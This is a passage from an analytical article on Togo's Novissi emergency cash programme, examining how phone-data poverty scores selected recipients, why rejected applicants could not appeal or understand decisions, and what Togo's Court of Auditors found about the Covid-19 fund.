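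Research on costs is more favourable to the ministry. According to J-PAL's summary, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) found that household surveys tend to select people more accurately in small programmes, while phone data are more cost-effective when a programme must screen many people on a small budget. J-PAL puts such budgets at often around US$10–50 per household screened. The rural phase planned to spend about US$26 per registrant, which is within that range, although it screened individuals rather than households.

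Some people whom the system identified as eligible waited about half a year for emergency aid. In a randomised trial within the programme, a lottery assigned 27,673 of the 49,083 eligible people who registered in November and December 2020 to immediate monthly payments, according to Aiken, Thakur and Blumenstock. The other 21,410 received the same total between May and August 2021, partly because there was not enough money to pay everyone at once.

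*Estimating Impact With Surveys Versus Digital Traces* (2025) is the team's evaluation of the payments, which J-PAL says improved recipients' food security, mental health and sense of their own economic position. Poor people the system missed presumably went without similar benefits. Lawson and her co-authors had expected the evaluation to measure exclusion errors too, but J-PAL's summary still uses the 4–21% estimate, which the researchers calculated from surveys done before the rural payments.

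## Who answered for the decisions and the money

Poor applicants whom the model missed had good reason to ask who had rejected them, why, and whether anyone could change the decision. Joshua Blumenstock, one of the Berkeley researchers who built the scores, had written about such cases six months before the rural phase began.

### The assurance of May 2020

On 14 May 2020 *Nature* published the essay *Machine learning can help get COVID-19 aid to those who need it most* (Blumenstock, 2020). The week before, Lawson and Shegun Adjadi Bakari, an adviser to Togo's president, had called Blumenstock on Zoom to ask how big data might help them find the people who most needed cash. They compared ordinary poverty maps with more detailed ones that machine learning had produced from satellite images. Lawson told him, "Frankly, this is blowing my mind."

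Blumenstock was warier. He called the risks of using private consumer data "immense" and wrote that going ahead without the usual years of trials made him "uneasy". But he said the new methods would work alongside conventional ones, with "tried and tested back-up options". Phone data "won't be used to disqualify anyone who would otherwise be eligible", he wrote, and might identify people whom other methods had missed. He added that human staff would check the models, verify who was using a phone and deal with "the inevitable appeals, frictions and failures".

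This was a researcher's description of good practice, not a government promise to applicants. Blumenstock was writing about Togo, Uganda and Bangladesh together, seven weeks before planning for the rural phase started. Lawson does not appear to have given the same assurance.

By November, an adult with a valid voter card registered in one of the 100 poorest cantons could be disqualified solely by a score based on phone data. Aiken, Blumenstock and their colleagues write that the programme used estimated wealth "to limit eligibility" to the poorest subscribers.

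The best defence is that the money covered only 29% of registrants, so any rule would have turned most of them away. No registrant already had a right to a payment that the score took away, and on this reading hardly anyone was "otherwise eligible". But the government had considered paying everyone in the poorest areas, and the score excluded some people who would have qualified under that rule. Phone data were also the only way to qualify in the rural phase, although Blumenstock had described them as an additional way. The shortage of money explains why the programme had to reject people, but not why it offered no other way to qualify.

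The programme could have avoided rejecting registrants by giving everyone less. Splitting the planned budget equally would have given each registrant about US$26, compared with roughly US$60 for a man and US$75 for a woman under the actual rules. Aiken and colleagues tested equal payments in a simulation that values money more the poorer its recipient is. It values a small extra payment to someone living on *y* dollars a day in proportion to 1/*y*³, so a dollar counts eight times as much for a person on US$1 a day as for a person on US$2.

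With that weighting, every selection method tested did better than equal payments when it used a suitable cut-off, and the phone model did best in the rural cantons. This is a decent argument for selecting recipients, but it leaves out whether applicants could understand or challenge the result.

The human checks Blumenstock had described were partly in place. The researchers calibrated the model on a new survey and discussed the choice of cantons with officials who knew the areas. The voter card confirmed who was applying, but not whose calls had produced the score, which could be another person's if the SIM card was shared.

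### What rejected applicants heard

Everyone who completed the phone menu received a message confirming their registration, and successful applicants then received a second message. Rejected applicants got no second message because they might still qualify later, according to Lawson and colleagues' 2023 process chart for the rural phase. The chart also shows that people who heard nothing typically rang the hotline, where an operator explained that the programme could still consider them. A summary elsewhere in the paper says applicants would learn their "eligibility status" by text message, but the detailed description agrees with the chart.

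The silence had a practical reason, since people who had already registered in the 100 cantons the government added in April 2021 could qualify without applying again. "You may be considered later" was accurate for them, but much less helpful to someone in the original 100 cantons whose score was too high. The researchers collected new survey data and retrained the model for the extension, but Lawson and colleagues don't say whether they rescored people the programme had already rejected.

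Applicants without a score could not be on the list of low scorers, so the programme treated them the same way as people it had judged too well off. If the 27% of registrations without phone records were spread evenly, this affected about 42,000 of the 154,238 registrants. Neither paper describes a back-up rule for applicants without a score, although the voter register contained their occupations and home areas.

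An applicant who heard nothing could not tell which of these things had happened. Some people may not have known whether they lived in an eligible canton. In the 2020 phone survey, most respondents could confidently name their village but did not always know their canton.

Lawson and her co-authors defend the programme's accountability in general terms, citing a "solid grievance redress mechanism" with a toll-free number that took complaints at every stage, including about enrolment decisions. Staff compiled a daily report of complaints received and resolved. The ministry began asking for the second code on the voter card because callers had reported fraudulent registrations. GiveDirectly also telephoned recipients and other villagers to check for problems.

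None of this was a way to appeal a score. The operators worked from a guide to frequently asked questions, and the ministry that employed the call centre had neither the scores nor the phone records. Lawson and colleagues describe no procedure for sending disputed cases to the researchers, and they don't report how many people complained or how many complaints succeeded. An outside auditor checked payment orders against the programme's rules every day, which could catch a payment to somebody who was not on the list but could not detect that a poor person had been wrongly left off it.

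The call centre could have run a modest appeals process by phone, asking rejected callers the few questions used in the proxy means test. Some callers would have lied, and every successful appeal would have used money meant for someone else. But reserving 5% of the places would have allowed about 2,200 successful appeals.

### The price of a rule that people could understand

Even the researchers would have struggled to give a rejected applicant a useful reason, since each score drew on hundreds of features. Aiken and colleagues published a ranking of the most important features, but it is based on how often the whole model used each one, so it doesn't explain an individual result.

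They could have explained a score by following the applicant's path through every decision tree in the model and adding up the corrections linked to each feature. This might have shown that a woman's score had risen mainly because she made many calls in a richer prefecture and often used mobile data. That would describe the calculation correctly, but it would not tell her whether the programme had misjudged her poverty. She could hardly appeal by disputing the calls, since she had made them. The explanation would also show other people how to lower their scores, which matters if a government uses the method repeatedly.

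Aiken and colleagues tested a much simpler rule, which selects the people who spend the least on their phones. They estimated spending at 50 FCFA per minute of calls and 30 FCFA per text message, then ranked subscribers by the total. An operator could explain the result in one sentence that anybody could understand.

The spending rule was a poor guide to poverty. In the rural phase it would have missed 68% of the poorest, compared with 53% for the full model. If 290 payments had been meant for the 290 poorest of 1,000 phone users, the rule would have reached about 93 of them, six more than a lottery. It would have required everyone's phone records for this small gain, and people could have gamed it by making fewer calls.

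People could also understand rules other than phone spending, such as paying farm workers first or paying everyone in the poorest prefectures. Under either rule, an operator could have given a reason that the caller could check, such as "the register lists you as a tailor", and someone could have corrected the entry if it was wrong. Choosing one of these two rules would have meant giving up the six to eight percentage points by which the model beat them.

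That loss may be too great to justify an understandable rule for a single round of emergency aid. The case for such a rule is stronger in a permanent programme, where the same mistake could exclude a family year after year.

### A university team choosing for a government

The ministry could not explain the scores partly because it had not produced them. *Poor Households in Togo*, a passage in the World Bank book *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* (Grosh, Leite and colleagues, 2022), notes that outside institutions rarely determine who is eligible for a government-led programme. It attributes this exception to the crisis and to the source of the money, which came mainly from GiveDirectly rather than the state. It also credits the team with "great care around data security and privacy".

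The book's assessment is not independent, because the Bank helped to pay for Novissi's development, and Lawson and her co-authors thank two of the book's editors, Phillippe Leite and Emil Tesliuc, for their advice. Even so, the note sets conditions for the future that Novissi did not meet. According to the note, Togo's new national identification agency, supervised by the presidency, is expected to assess eligibility for several programmes. This would require trained staff and regulations that allow only the agency selecting recipients to handle the data directly. People would also have to give informed consent, either when they applied for aid or when they signed up with a phone operator.

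These conditions would make it clearer who was responsible, because an applicant could complain to one public agency that held both the data and the power to change the decision. Its hotline staff could also look into a disputed score. But the conditions would remove a protection Lawson relies on when she defends Novissi, which is that the government never saw the phone records. Officials could misuse call histories unless another body, such as the data protection authority, could inspect what the agency did.

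Lawson does not appear to have said publicly who should answer for a wrong score. The paper she co-signed attributes general oversight of the programme to the government and responsibility for the method to the researchers, but does not specify who made the final decision in disputed cases.

### What the Court of Auditors found

A separate dispute concerns the state's Covid-19 spending. On 1 February 2023, Togo's Court of Auditors published an 86-page report on the government's pandemic response fund, which spent FCFA 108 billion (€165 million) in 2020, according to Africanews' *Togo in uproar* (2023). The Court found that some payments were not priorities or had no direct link to the pandemic. The most prominent case was the commerce ministry's purchase of 31,500 tonnes of rice for €13 million, for which the auditors found no trace of an order. They also found that some cash transfers had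 gone to ineligible people.

The details about Novissi come from a hostile source, *Togo / Le programme Novissi vanté en Corée du Sud* (Agbemebio, 2026), an opinion piece on the Togolese news site Icilome. Kokou Agbemebio writes that the Court sent Lawson letters about several irregularities, without result. He says the ministry did not follow a government decree when it transferred money to the accounts of Togocom and Moov, or when it accounted for that money. He also says it made some payments without a legal basis and failed to apply article 13 of the decree.

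Agbemebio puts the sum at FCFA 11.3 billion for 566,567 people in Greater Lomé and Tchaoudjo, about a tenth of what the fund spent that year. His count of recipients is close to the World Bank's, so he probably had official figures. He dates the decree to 2 July 2020 but says the payments ended on 9 June, and he doesn't explain the discrepancy. The decree may have covered later payments or required the ministry to account for earlier ones. Responsibility for the transfers may also have been shared, since Lawson and colleagues say the finance ministry paid the money into the operators' accounts.

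These findings concern public money spent in 2020 and the procedures for paying it out, not the algorithm. GiveDirectly, not the state, paid for the transfers in the rural phase. The ineligible recipients the Court identified are therefore not evidence that the phone model selected the wrong people.

The report caused an outcry. Gerry Taama, an opposition member of parliament, called for sanctions, and 11 civil society groups demanded a judicial inquiry, according to Global Voices' *Reports on COVID fund management show scale of corruption in Africa* (2023). Nathaniel Olympio, another opposition politician, calculated that irregularities affected FCFA 39.4 billion, or 21% of a fund he put at FCFA 183.5 billion.

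The government replied on 9 February. It welcomed what it described as the Court's view that spending on barrier, response and health measures was "compliant, regular and sincere". It argued that extreme urgency could explain expenses that broke the rules, and said the Court "did not establish a report of embezzlement or fraud", as Africanews reported. This reply answers the accusation of theft better than the complaint about poor accounts, because a ministry can pay the right people and still fail to document the transfers. The statements quoted in the press also do not address the finding that some recipients of cash transfers were ineligible.

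This reply came from the government as a whole, not from Lawson. Agbemebio writes that Lawson later went before the National Assembly to justify herself "sans convaincre grand monde" (without convincing many people). He gives no date and does not report her arguments. No fuller account of her answer to the Court appears to be public.

The International Budget Partnership, a non-profit that campaigns for open public budgets, viewed Novissi more favourably. Its brief *Togo's gender-sensitive cash transfer program*, part of a series on good practice in fiscal openness and accountability, praises the programme as innovative, particularly for paying women more. The ministry published daily figures for registrations and recipients on social media, so the programme was open in a way that many emergency schemes are not. But daily totals don't show whether officials followed the rules when they moved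 the money, which is what the Court examined. The brief also calls Novissi an early attempt at a universal income, although the programme never paid everyone.

### After Novissi

Lawson and her co-authors proposed making future programmes less dependent on improvised data. In 2023 they wrote that the government was using US$72 million from the World Bank to build an identification system for everyone in the country. That system would support a social registry where people could apply for help and update their details through several channels. The Bank had also approved more money for Togo's in-person cash programme.

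Progress was slower than the researchers had expected. Aiken and colleagues wrote in 2022 that Togo planned to create both the identification system and the registry that year. In September 2023 Lawson and colleagues still described the identification system as under construction.

A registry would make appeals easier because it records facts that a family can check, such as the number of children or the type of roof. But Lawson and colleagues also suggest that governments could build a registry through household visits and then update it with remotely collected data. If phone records changed a family's status between visits, the family could again lose aid for reasons nobody could explain to them.

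There is no sign that Togo has used phone scores to choose recipients since the rural phase ended in August 2021. Blumenstock argued in his 2020 essay that any infringement of rights in an emergency should end when the emergency does, and the programme seems to have met that standard.

Lawson still presents Novissi as a model. On 21 October 2026 she spoke in Seoul at a summit that the World Bank hosted with two South Korean ministries. The World Bank's *Global AI and Digital Summit* (2026) says the organisers promised to highlight "responsible AI that builds trust". She presented Novissi alongside an AI training programme, a project to collect data in Togo's languages, and a plan to connect schools and clinics to the internet. The sponsored article on allAfrica uses Novissi as the example of putting data to use, and describes it as a programme that identified the most vulnerable people digitally.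 Neither that article nor Agbemebio's lists the social registry among the projects she presented.

Agbemebio published his attack on 2 November under a headline that ended with the word "Ridicule!". He asked how the government could present a "programme à scandale" abroad as a success. His complaint is entirely about the money. He treats Novissi as a scheme that ended in June 2020 and doesn't mention the rural phase, the phone records or the people the model rejected. Lawson does not appear to have replied to him.
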